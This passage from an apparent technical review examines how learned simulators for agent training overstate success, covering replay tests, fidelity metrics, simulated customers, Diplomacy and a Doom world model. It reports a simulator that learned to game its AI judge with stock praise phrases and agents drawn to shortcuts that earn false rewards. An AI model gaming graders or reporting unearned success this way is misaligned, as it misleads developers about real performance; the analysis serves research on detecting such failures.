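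| DreamDojo 2B, after GR-1 training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, after GR-1 training | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | 92% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

The smaller DreamDojo model fits the hypothesis. Training on successful recordings made it much better at normal tasks and worse at showing failures. The number of failures it preserved probably fell from 19 to 9, since nearly all the percentages in the last column correspond to 39 test cases per model. The larger DreamDojo model does not show the same change, because its failure preservation was already 12.8% before this training.

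A model can also score high on failure preservation because it rarely completes tasks at all. Wan 2.1 has the highest score, but it also fails the normal task in one of the published examples. Happy Horse and Wan 2.2 are more informative because they complete over 90% of normal tasks and still preserve more than half of the failures, which shows that optimism bias does not simply rise with competence.

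Wan 2.2 was also given an instruction describing a robot that "attempts to lift the carton but failed". In the video it generated, the robot grasps the milk carton and lifts it cleanly. The instruction stated the failure in words, so the model did not have to infer it from motor commands. All 16 sampled frames passed a check for distorted or vanishing objects, so a test of visual quality would have rated the video highly.

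The benchmark has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues assume that every altered action fails, without testing any of them on a robot. A hand with half the grip force might still hold a light object, so a video showing success could be correct. They also report two conflicting sets of human ratings. A table in the main text lists optimism bias as 23.3% for DreamDojo 2B and 50.0% for Wan 2.1, while the appendix gives 83.3% and 3.4%. The automated scores are closer to the appendix figures.

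These results show that a simulator can learn to expect success, but not that language-model simulators do. Language models learn from demonstrations, but also from manuals, forum questions and program logs, which contain many error messages. The models in EnvSimBench rarely treated a failing action as successful, but they had access to both the state and the program code.

A text simulator can also look optimistic because it doesn't know who will oppose a plan. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) studies Diplomacy, a board game in which several players move at once. When the model did not receive the other players' moves, plans succeeded more often in its simulation than in the game engine. Missing information does not explain the whole gap, because plans still succeeded less often when replayed in the engine even if the model had received those moves.

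### Simulated users who cooperate too readily

In customer-service tasks, a language model often plays the customer. The customer is part of the agent's environment, so an unusually helpful one makes the task easier even if every tool works correctly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a predecessor of the τ²-bench tasks used to test Gecko. They recruited 451 people to play the customers and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, keeping the agent, tools and grading program the same.

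The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and to cooperate when the agent made mistakes, so the agent had less to find out. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

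But the agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role, not to greater realism. If so, a strict simulated customer may be just as unrealistic as a lenient one.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

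The human baseline has its own limits, because the participants were paid to act out written instructions and a customer with a real missing parcel may be less patient. The results are still direct evidence of leniency in text, although the leniency comes from the simulated customer's manner and not from false confirmations by the tools.

### How a simulator learned to praise itself

The reward used to train a simulator can encourage false confirmations more directly. The last stage of training for Qwen-AgentWorld's simulator uses reinforcement learning, and the reward should reflect how closely the simulator reproduces the real environment.

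For each example, the simulator reads the history and the agent's latest action, reasons about what will happen and writes a predicted observation. A judging model scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The reward is the sum of these five scores, so it ranges from 5 to 25. Training then makes high-scoring predictions more likely.

The judge's score is only an estimate of fidelity, and the Qwen Team found that the simulator learned to exploit the judge's biases. It began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Training reinforced both behaviours because they raised the score, even though they didn't make the simulation more accurate.

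After a successful call, such a phrase only adds text that a real tool would not have returned. It is more harmful when the real tool would have rejected the call, because an agent practising in the simulator will read this hallucinated success as confirmation that its action worked.

The Qwen Team took three countermeasures:

- **Rule-based checks.** Some examples come with a small program that tests whether the prediction is correct and awards either 0 or 25 points. The team combine the judge's scores and the program's results in a ratio of 9:1.
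- **Exact matching.** The judge's instructions separate content that has one correct value from content that can vary, such as timestamps. The judge must compare fixed content exactly, so praise in its place earns nothing.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The software passes only the predicted observation to the judge. Praise in the simulator's reasoning therefore cannot affect the score.

These measures leave some room for the same behaviour. Hiding the reasoning does not remove praise from the observation itself, and exact matching does not cover open-ended content. The effect of the rule-based checks depends on how the 9:1 ratio is applied. If it weights the two scores within each example, a strong bias in the judge can outweigh the program. In a hypothetical case, a false confirmation that gets 25 points from the judge and 0 from the program earns 22.5, while an accurate reply that gets 20 from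 the judge and 25 from the program earns 20.5. If the ratio instead describes how many examples each method scores, most examples have no program to correct the judge.

The team also tried two other rewards. In the first, the judge saw the real observation and decided whether the current simulator or its starting version had predicted it more closely. This gave the judge a fixed reference, but training progressed slowly, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible and differed only in wording. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely progressed, mainly because the judge rejected too many accurate predictions. This reward would also be a poor defence against leniency, since a false confirmation can look exactly like a real one.

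### When one model simulates and grades

The self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld raised the simulator's own reward, but in the Simia system an already trained simulator also decides the agent's reward. Early completion does more damage in this kind of setup, because the same false reply can mislead the agent, end the task and count as evidence of success.

In the refund example, suppose the agent issues a refund for an order whose return period has ended, and the simulator writes that the refund has gone through. Based on its own confirmation, the same model then treats the customer's request as fulfilled, ends the conversation and gives the agent the full reward. Because the conversation ends early, the agent has no chance to look up the order, where it might have found that no payment existed.

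A simple calculation shows why the grader needs its own evidence. If the simulator writes a false confirmation in a share f of failing rollouts, and the grader accepts a share m of those confirmations, then f × m of failing rollouts receive a false reward. Suppose f is 20%. A grader that can check the shop's real records might accept 10% of the false confirmations, which gives a false reward in 2% of failing rollouts. A grader that reads only the conversation might accept 95%, which gives 19%.

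Using a different model as the grader helps little if its only evidence is the same conversation. It may still catch contradictions that the simulator missed, and it is less likely to repeat the simulator's mistakes. A single model in both roles might, for instance, wrongly apply a 60-day return period when it approves a refund and again when it grades the result.

Language models can often recognise progress from real observations. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R-WOM* with 98 pairs of excerpts from attempts at web tasks, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. Three models had to choose the more promising excerpt in each pair and were right in 83.7% to 86.7% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

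The models were less reliable when they had to describe a whole procedure themselves. Mei and colleagues asked them for complete plans for 40 tasks on websites and desktop software, and one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared all the plans with official instructions. Only 50% to 65% of the plans agreed with the instructions. When the models could read relevant tutorials first, agreement rose to 85% to 95%. The two tests use different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a model can judge progress fairly well and still invent steps the real software does not support.

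Grading is harder for a model that also simulates the environment than for one that chooses between two real excerpts. The combined model has to grade a single attempt, using observations it generated itself. If it invents a page confirming that a form was submitted, a correct reading of that page leads to the wrong verdict, because the page does show progress.

There is also evidence that judging models do not always favour success. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than the participants did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A combined simulator and grader may therefore be lenient mainly because it treats its own replies as accurate when grading.

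Replacing the judge with a program brings other disagreements with human ratings. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures as successful. They rated 33% of those it marked as successes as failures or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues note that the program cannot recognise a correct refusal or an alternative solution. However, customers cannot see the database, so some participants may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the task was done.

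R-WoM, a system by Mei and colleagues, reduces the risk of inflated scores by having one model imagine the results of several possible actions and rank them, instead of scoring each as a failure, partial progress or a success. On real desktop tasks, ranking raised the agent's success rate by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The gain appeared with all three models, but for two of them it was not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

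Ranking removes leniency that affects every option equally, but it does not help if the simulator is lenient only towards some actions. A simulator that wrongly accepts ineligible refunds will still rank an immediate refund above a careful check of the order. The damage in R-WoM is limited because the agent carries out only the chosen action and then sees the real result, whereas an agent trained entirely in simulation has no real results to correct it during training.

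Rescaling the scores has a similar limit. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a method that uses a language model's predictions of experimental results as rewards. At every training step, WMRL adjusts the predictions to fit some real results but preserves their order. This can correct general optimism, but if the model ranked a failed experiment above a successful one, the error remains. The paper's own method, LM2LM, instead adds the real results of a few top-rated proposals to the records that the predicting model reads, which can change the order.

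Ko and colleagues' simulator also writes both the log and the score, but the system runs a selected program for real whenever its predicted score is better than any before it. A falsely predicted record therefore cannot become the final submission unchecked. False successes that fall short of a record can still escape the check and influence which programs the agent writes next. The system also never runs programs that the simulator predicts will exceed the time limit, so it cannot detect when that prediction is too strict.

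## Measuring optimism by replaying simulated successes in reality

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env by repeating the agent's simulated actions in the real environment, which shows how many simulated successes were false. Most evaluations of simulators instead compare each simulated reply with the real one and average the results, which takes less work. The average shows how accurate a simulator is, but not whether its mistakes help or hurt the agent.

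### Why fidelity scores hide the direction of error

To build AgentWorldBench, the benchmark introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team ran five strong agents on nine established sets of tasks, recorded what the real environments returned, and selected 2,170 single steps. At each step, the simulator predicts the next observation from the real history. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real observation and scores it on the same five criteria as the judge in Qwen-AgentWorld's training. The benchmark averages these scores and rescales them to a maximum of 100.

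The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model has the best overall score, 58.71, with GPT-5.4 close behind at 58.25. These scores are not percentages of correct replies. When the team tried three judging models, the absolute scores differed, but the rankings of the simulators were nearly the same. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing simulators than for deciding whether one is good enough.

The score also doesn't measure leniency. A simulator that confirms refunds the real shop rejects could receive the same score as one that rejects refunds the real shop grants. The judge could tell these errors apart because it reads the real observation, and its instructions for software engineering require it to check whether each command succeeded or failed. But the average combines both kinds of error.

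The choice of agents may also hide leniency. Most of the steps in text environments come from Claude Opus 4.6, which probably makes few invalid calls. If so, the benchmark gives simulators few opportunities to accept one.

Similarity scores can also misjudge how much an error matters. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering 100 real observations in two ways. One alteration removed irrelevant content, such as products the agent did not want, and the other removed the target of the agent's next action, such as the product it was about to click. A useful metric should score the second alteration lower, because it makes the next action impossible.

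| Metric | Irrelevant content removed | Target removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Same next action chosen | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Behavior Consistency | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three metrics score the loss of the target as the milder error. Removing one product leaves most of the page unchanged, and GPT-4o compared the two pages without knowing what the agent did next. The last two metrics account for the agent's next action and correctly score the loss as the more serious error. AgentWorldBench's judge has more detailed instructions than GPT-4o had here, including a rule against omitting critical information, so it may handle such cases better.

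But removing a target makes the task harder, so this test covers an error that makes the simulation too strict. None of the six alterations in the full experiment adds a false sign of success, such as a confirmation or a matching product that doesn't exist. The results show that text similarity can miss errors that change the agent's decision, but not that any of these metrics detects leniency.

### How the replay test works

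In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) judge simulators by the outcome of whole tasks. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate four text environments. Two are ALFWorld and SciWorld, the household and laboratory games from the Trace2Env experiments. The others are TextWorld, an adventure game with locked doors and hidden objects, and WebShop, a mock online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. "Reality" here means the original game or shop program.

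Seven agents attempted tasks in each environment, which gave three success rates:

- **Real** is the agent's success rate in the real environment.
- **WM**, for "world model", is its success rate in the simulator, which also decides whether the task is complete.
- **W2R**, for "world model to real", is the success rate when the researchers replay the actions from the simulated rollouts in the real environment.

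Li and colleagues summarise the results as a consistency ratio, W2R/Real. A ratio near 1 means actions chosen in the simulator work about as often as actions chosen in the real environment. But the ratio leaves out WM, so it cannot show whether the simulator overstated the agent's success.

In the refund example, Policy B issues every refund immediately and succeeds on 50% of tasks in the real shop. If the simulator accepts 40% of ineligible refunds, the policy succeeds on 70% of tasks in simulation. On replay, the real payment system rejects the ineligible refunds and success falls back to 50%. The consistency ratio is 50/50 = 1.00, even though 20% of all tasks ended in a hallucinated success. The difference WM − W2R is 20 percentage points, equal to the share of hallucinated successes.

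In general, let N be the number of tasks, F the number that succeed only in simulation, and M the number that succeed only on replay. Then:

WM − W2R = (F − M) / N

F counts the hallucinated successes, and M counts the tasks where actions that work in reality failed in the simulator. Since M cannot be negative, the share of tasks with a hallucinated success is at least WM − W2R. It may be higher, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the difference. Publishing F and M separately would avoid this problem.

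### Where simulated success disappears on replay

GPT-4o-mini completed 100% of its TextWorld tasks in the Qwen2.5-7B simulator, but only 69.36% of those action sequences succeeded when replayed in the real game. At least three in ten of the simulated successes were therefore false. Comparing success rates alone would not have revealed this, because the agent completed 97.44% of the tasks when it played the real game directly.

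In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo scored 36.79% in reality, 50.00% in the same simulator and 36.60% when its simulated actions were replayed in reality. Its consistency ratio is 0.99, yet at least 27% of its simulated successes were false. The simulator predicted 98.6% of single SciWorld steps exactly, so high accuracy on single steps does not rule out false successes over whole tasks.

The same SciWorld simulator was too strict with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 45.64% in simulation and 57.95% on replay. In at least 12% of tasks, the simulator did not register success for actions that succeeded on replay. This simulator's average WM − W2R over the seven agents is only 1.0 point because positive and negative differences largely cancel.

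The next table gives the averages for both simulators, in percent except for the last column.

| Simulator and environment | Real | WM | W2R | WM − W2R | W2R/Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | −1.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen, SciWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
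| Llama, ALFWorld | 61.5 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama, SciWorld | 45.4 | 46.5 | 40.5 | 5.9 | 0.89 |
| Llama, TextWorld | 99.5 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 9.1 | 0.88 |
| Llama, WebShop | 30.2 | 26.4 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0.76 |

One figure here differs from the paper, which prints a W2R average of 30.52% for the Llama simulator in SciWorld, although the seven rows average 40.54%. The paper's own ratio of 0.89 also fits the higher figure. The misprint would make WM − W2R appear to be 16 points instead of 6.

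WebShop has the lowest ratios, but the Qwen simulator's main fault there is that it is too strict. On average, the agents completed 30.17% of tasks in the real shop, 21.79% in simulation and 20.13% on replay. Few simulated successes disappeared on replay, but the agents succeeded less often in simulation than in the real shop. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the variety of search results, and starting from real search results nearly eliminated it for GPT-4o. If the simulated results omit the right product, the agent cannot select it, so its actions also fail on replay.

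TextWorld has the largest average differences. The simulator does not receive its full starting state, so it may have to guess where objects are. An agent that finds a key in an invented place will fail on replay. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator receives the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. This probably helps, but SciWorld's results for GPT-4-turbo show that it is not enough.

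Almost every success in the prompted simulator from the Trace2Env experiments failed on replay. Li and colleagues instead trained their ALFWorld simulator on 40,000 recorded rollouts, and the average success rate barely fell on replay. Language models can therefore simulate ALFWorld well over whole tasks if they have enough data and know the starting state.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Each environment's test set contains 200 games, so one percentage point is about two games. Some runs also appear to be missing, because a rate such as 69.36% is not a whole number of successes out of 200.

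### When a better ratio hides more leniency

Li and colleagues also tested whether a simulator improves when it learns from several agents. They trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 rollouts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 rollouts from each of four agents, and tested both with four other agents. The average consistency ratio was 0.83 for the first simulator and 0.91 for the second, which they present as evidence that varied training data helps a simulator generalise.

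The success rates support a less favourable reading:

| Average for the four other agents | WM | W2R | WM − W2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4o only | 25.9% | 33.3% | −7.4 |
| Trained on four agents | 43.5% | 33.7% | 9.8 |

With the mixed training data, simulated success rose much more than replay success, which barely changed, and the simulator went from too strict to too lenient. Simulated success (WM) exceeded replay success (W2R) for all eight agents, compared with two before. The average ratio rose mainly because of GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio went from 0.49 to 0.81 when its replay success increased from 6.15% to 10.26%.

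One possible cause is that the mixed data contained more successes. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the four agents that supplied it, complete about two thirds of SciWorld tasks, while GPT-4o completes about a third. This would fit the idea that training on successful examples teaches simulators to predict success. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the mixed data also differed in other ways.

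### Rewarding simulators for preserving the agent's next action

Huang and colleagues turned their Behavior Consistency metric into a training reward. The idea is that a simulated observation should make the agent's next action as likely as the real observation does. Their method uses a reference agent, a language model that stays fixed during training. For an observation s, it calculates the average log-probability per token of the next action a* that an expert agent took in a recorded rollout, given the history h:

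ℓ(s) = (1/|a*|) · log π_ref(a* | h, s)

Here |a*| is the number of tokens in the action. The reward compares the simulated observation ŝ with the real observation s:

R = −|ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s)|

The reward R is highest, at zero, when the action is equally likely after both observations. For training, Huang and colleagues convert R to exp(R), which lies between 0 and 1. For an action of one token, exp(R) equals the smaller of the two probabilities divided by the larger.

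Suppose the real shop rejects an ineligible refund and the expert then escalates the request to staff. The reference agent gives this escalation a probability of 0.6 after the real rejection. If the simulator writes a false confirmation instead, the probability might drop to 0.06, and the simulator would score 0.1.

The absolute value also penalises observations that make the right action too easy. Suppose the expert clicked the correct product on a page crowded with similar ones, and the reference agent gives that click a probability of 0.4. If the simulator omits the similar products, the probability might rise to 0.8, and the simulator would score 0.5 even though its page makes the right choice more likely. Huang and colleagues include this penalty because a simulator that leaves out constraints or makes signs of success too obvious can raise simulated success while lowering success on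 replay.

The reward requires a recorded next action, and the last step of a task has none, so the reward cannot directly correct a simulator that falsely declares a task complete. It can also miss a false confirmation earlier in the task if the recorded next action is equally likely after a confirmation or a rejection. For example, an expert might look up the order in either case.

Huang and colleagues used this reward to further train Li and colleagues' simulators for TextWorld and WebShop. Their main measure is pairwise consistency, the share of tasks completed in the real environment that also succeed on replay. Unlike W2R/Real, it compares results task by task, so a new success on one task cannot offset a lost success on another.

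With the Qwen simulator in WebShop, pairwise consistency rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for the agent Qwen3-8B, from 0.455 to 0.485 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.760 to 0.840 for GPT-4o and from 0.730 to 0.740 for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B completed just 29 of the 200 real tasks, so its gain represents only four more tasks. The gains for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 represent about one task each.

Pairwise consistency improved in 13 of the 16 combinations of environment, simulator and agent (two environments, two simulators and four agents) and stayed the same in the other three. The average gain was 0.051. Training with word overlap as the reward did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that the choice of reward matters. But Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, and combinations that share a simulator are not independent evidence.

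Pairwise consistency excludes every task that the agent fails in reality, so it does not directly measure hallucinated success. The table shows WM − W2R, which includes those tasks, in percentage points for the Qwen simulator before and after training with the new reward.

| Agent | TextWorld, before | TextWorld, after | WebShop, before | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 29.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
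| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

With the Llama simulator included, the average difference fell only from 11.7 to 10.1 points. It fell in 11 of the 16 combinations and rose in five. The reward therefore preserved more of the agents' real successes but removed only a small part of the excess simulated success. Almost half of Qwen3-32B's successes in the improved TextWorld simulator still failed on replay.

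### Inflated scores for weak agents

The new reward had a larger effect on the scores of very weak agents. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, completed none of the 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game, but the original simulator counted 85 (42.5%) as completed. Training the simulator with the new reward reduced that number to 19 (9.5%).

Qwen3-1.7B completed seven tasks in the real game. The number of tasks it completed only in simulation fell from 69 to 34. GPT-5 completed every task in the real game, so the simulators produced no such false positives for it.

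Huang and colleagues describe these false positives as tasks that fail on replay, but the totals match the agents' own attempts in the real game. The comparison is therefore between WM and Real. For Qwen3-0.6B, it is still strong evidence of leniency. The agent reached the 50-step limit in every real game but in only 57.5% of games in the original simulator, which declared success in all the others.

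A ranking of agents would not reveal this problem. In TextWorld, the original simulator's ranking correlated with the real one at 0.846, so the simulator could still help a developer choose between agents. But it would mislead a developer deciding whether a weak agent is ready to use.

Li and colleagues suggest that results are poor with weak agents because these agents take actions that GPT-4o rarely took. The simulators learned from GPT-4o's rollouts, so they had little data for predicting what those actions would do. Their predictions don't always inflate the agent's success rate, though. In WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B completed 6.5% of tasks in reality but only 4.5% in the original simulator. Agent weakness also doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-32B, which completed 97% of real TextWorld tasks but only 49% when its actions from the original simulator were replayed in reality.

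The simulator may be too lenient in one respect on WebShop, despite the low scores there. In the real shop, the smallest agent fails mostly by buying the wrong item, which ends the task. In simulation, nearly all failures occur because the agent reaches the step limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the simulator does not reproduce the signal that ends a purchase, and that agents get stuck in loops on long pages. If the task continues after a wrong purchase, the agent can try again, which the real shop would not allow.

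### Diplomacy: plans that succeed only against imagined opponents

The simulators discussed so far predicted how a game or shop responds to one agent. In Diplomacy, a board game with simultaneous moves, the outcome also depends on what the other players do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* uses a replay test to measure how much a simulator overestimates plans when it must also predict those players' moves.

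Each of the 500 tests starts from a different board and lasts ten game phases. DipNet, an existing Diplomacy program, chooses the agent's orders. The agent succeeds if it finishes with at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as it had at the start. When DipNet played directly in the real game engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of tests.

The researchers then had language models simulate the game. In one version, the simulator received only the agent's orders, and in the other it also received the other players' orders.

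| Simulator | Other players' orders | WM | W2R | WM − W2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | given | 55.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% | 43.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | given | 41.0% | 41.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | hidden | 61.0% | 38.0% | 23.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | given | 18.2% | 34.2% | −16.0 |

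With the other players' orders hidden, at least 49% of the successes in Qwen3-8B's simulation were false. Most of the excess successes disappeared when the simulator received these orders, so its main problem was predicting the opponents, not knowing the rules. GPT-6-Luna became much too strict because it often failed to maintain a valid board, and the researchers counted those games as failures.

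In this replay, the opponents choose new orders on the true board instead of repeating their simulated ones, and any of the agent's orders that are illegal there have no effect. A plan can therefore fail because the opponents respond to a board that the simulator did not predict. This makes the test realistic, but individual lenient steps are then not the only source of the difference.

A second experiment shows how this optimism affects planning. The agent proposed several sets of orders, the simulator predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the one with the best prediction. When the opponents' orders were hidden from the simulator, the predicted gain of the chosen orders grew as the agent considered more options, but the real gain did not. Choosing the highest prediction favours options whose value the simulator overestimated, and a longer list is more likely to contain a large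 overestimate. When the simulator's input included the opponents' orders, considering more options did improve the real result.

### What replay misses

A replay repeats a fixed list of actions, so the agent cannot respond when the real environment returns something unexpected. This is why Qwen3-32B can do so well when it plays the real TextWorld game directly and so badly on replay. When it plays directly, it can look elsewhere if a key is not in the first drawer. The replay shows that many of its simulated successes were false, but not that its policy is poor.

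Replay can also miss lenient steps. If the simulator accepts an invalid action that has no effect in reality, the remaining actions may still complete the task. The replay then counts as a success, although the agent received a false confirmation.

The real environment also has to start in the state that the simulator assumed. Games can return to an exact starting position, but a live shop may have sold the product since the simulation. When the simulator invents the starting state, as it did with the food-delivery cart, there may be no matching real state. An instruction to remove the ribeye would fail on replay because there is no ribeye, even though the simulator handled the removal correctly.

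Randomness makes failed replays harder to interpret. If a real server randomly rejects 2% of valid calls, and every call must work the first time, a sequence of ten calls succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). An agent that could retry would do better. Developers can estimate how often randomness causes failures by replaying successful rollouts from the real environment and counting how many fail.

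The agent and the simulator can vary between runs too. Huang and colleagues turned off random sampling in their tests because sampling can make a simulator look less consistent than it is. Turning it off does not always remove the variation. In the Diplomacy study, the researchers repeated 17 prompts with random sampling off, and GPT-6-Sol gave identical predictions every time for only three.

Finally, some actions, such as deleting a customer's records or sending a real payment, are too dangerous or costly to replay just to check whether a simulated success was genuine. A developer may be able to replay them in a test account, but the result is informative only if that account enforces the same rules as the live system.

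## How training turns a lenient error into a bad policy

A replay test measures a simulator's errors for a fixed agent, but training changes the agent in the direction set by the simulator's rewards. If a lenient error leads to a reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action that triggered the error.

### The agent that made fireballs vanish

The best-known example predates language-model simulators. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom where the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

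"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 games of Doom played at random and trained neural networks to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent dies. It then trained the agent entirely inside this learned model, using an evolutionary method that favours the versions that survive longest. In some rollouts, the agent moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving, though movement has neither effect in the real game.

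The agent could also read the learned model's internal memory, which made such flaws easier to find. An agent that trains with a language-model simulator normally sees only the simulator's replies.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are, and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives the average scores and the variation between games.

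| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. This happened because the monsters in the model never shot at this setting, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy got a perfect score and the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a different problem, because there the model rewarded one particular way of moving.

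The best agent was trained in a model somewhat harder than the real game. Training in an even harder model produced a worse agent.

Temperature had a similar effect in *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that trains customer-service agents. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and a real database enforced the rules. With the customer at temperature 0.1, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

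The developers conclude that the low-temperature agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from one predictable customer. They infer this from the scores. Because GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, the test shows that what the agent learned did not transfer to another simulator, but not whether it would transfer to real people.

### Why lenient errors grow and strict errors fade

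Suppose an agent occasionally skips a check and the simulator wrongly accepts the result. The rollout earns a reward, so training makes the agent skip the check more often. The agent then collects more false rewards in the next batch of rollouts.

A strict error, by contrast, affects the agent's score less and less as training continues. If the simulator refuses a valid action, the rollout gets no reward, so the agent tries that action less often. The agent may stop using a useful action, but it can still succeed if another approach works.

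In the Diplomacy planning experiment, the agent tended to choose orders that the simulator overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. For example, suppose ten policies each succeed in 50% of real tasks, and a simulator independently rates each one 10 points too high or too low with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one is 99.9%, so the highest-rated policy will almost certainly score 60% in simulation but succeed in only 50% of real tasks.

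### Solving the refund example

In the refund example, policy A succeeds in 80% of tasks in both the simulator and the real shop. Policy B, which refunds everyone at once, succeeds in simulation on the eligible half of the requests and on a fraction q of the ineligible half. Its simulated score is therefore

0.5 + 0.5q

Policy B overtakes policy A when 0.5 + 0.5q > 0.8, which means q > 0.6.

| False acceptance rate q | Policy A, simulated and real | Policy B, simulated | Policy B, real |
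|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 50% |

Training usually moves an agent from one policy to another gradually. Let p be the share of tasks in which the agent follows policy B. With q = 0.7, its simulated score is 0.8 + 0.05p and its real score is 0.8 − 0.3p. As p rises from 0 to 1, a developer who watches only the training curve sees success rise from 80% to 85%, while real success falls from 80% to 50%.

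The threshold of 0.6 is specific to this example. If 60% of requests were eligible and policy A still needlessly escalated two in five of the eligible ones, A would succeed in 76% of tasks. Policy B would really succeed in 60%, but a false acceptance rate above 0.4 would put it ahead of A in simulation.

The calculation also allows only one attempt per refund. If the simulator's leniency varies from sample to sample, the agent can retry a rejected request. With a false acceptance rate of 0.3 per attempt and independent replies, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A rate that looks safe for single calls can therefore be too high for an agent that retries. If the leniency is systematic, retrying doesn't help, but the agent can learn which kinds of invalid request always go through.

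A policy that checked every order and never made a mistake would score 100% in both places, so policy B could not match it unless q reached 1. At q = 0.7, the shortcut scores higher than policy A only because policy A makes mistakes. At q = 1, checking does not improve the agent's score, and a step limit could be enough to favour the shortcut.

### When strict errors do as much damage

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general formula for the loss from choosing by an imperfect score. Let f(x) be the real score of policy x and f̂(x) its simulated score. Let x* be the best policy in reality and x̂ the best in simulation. Then:

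f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

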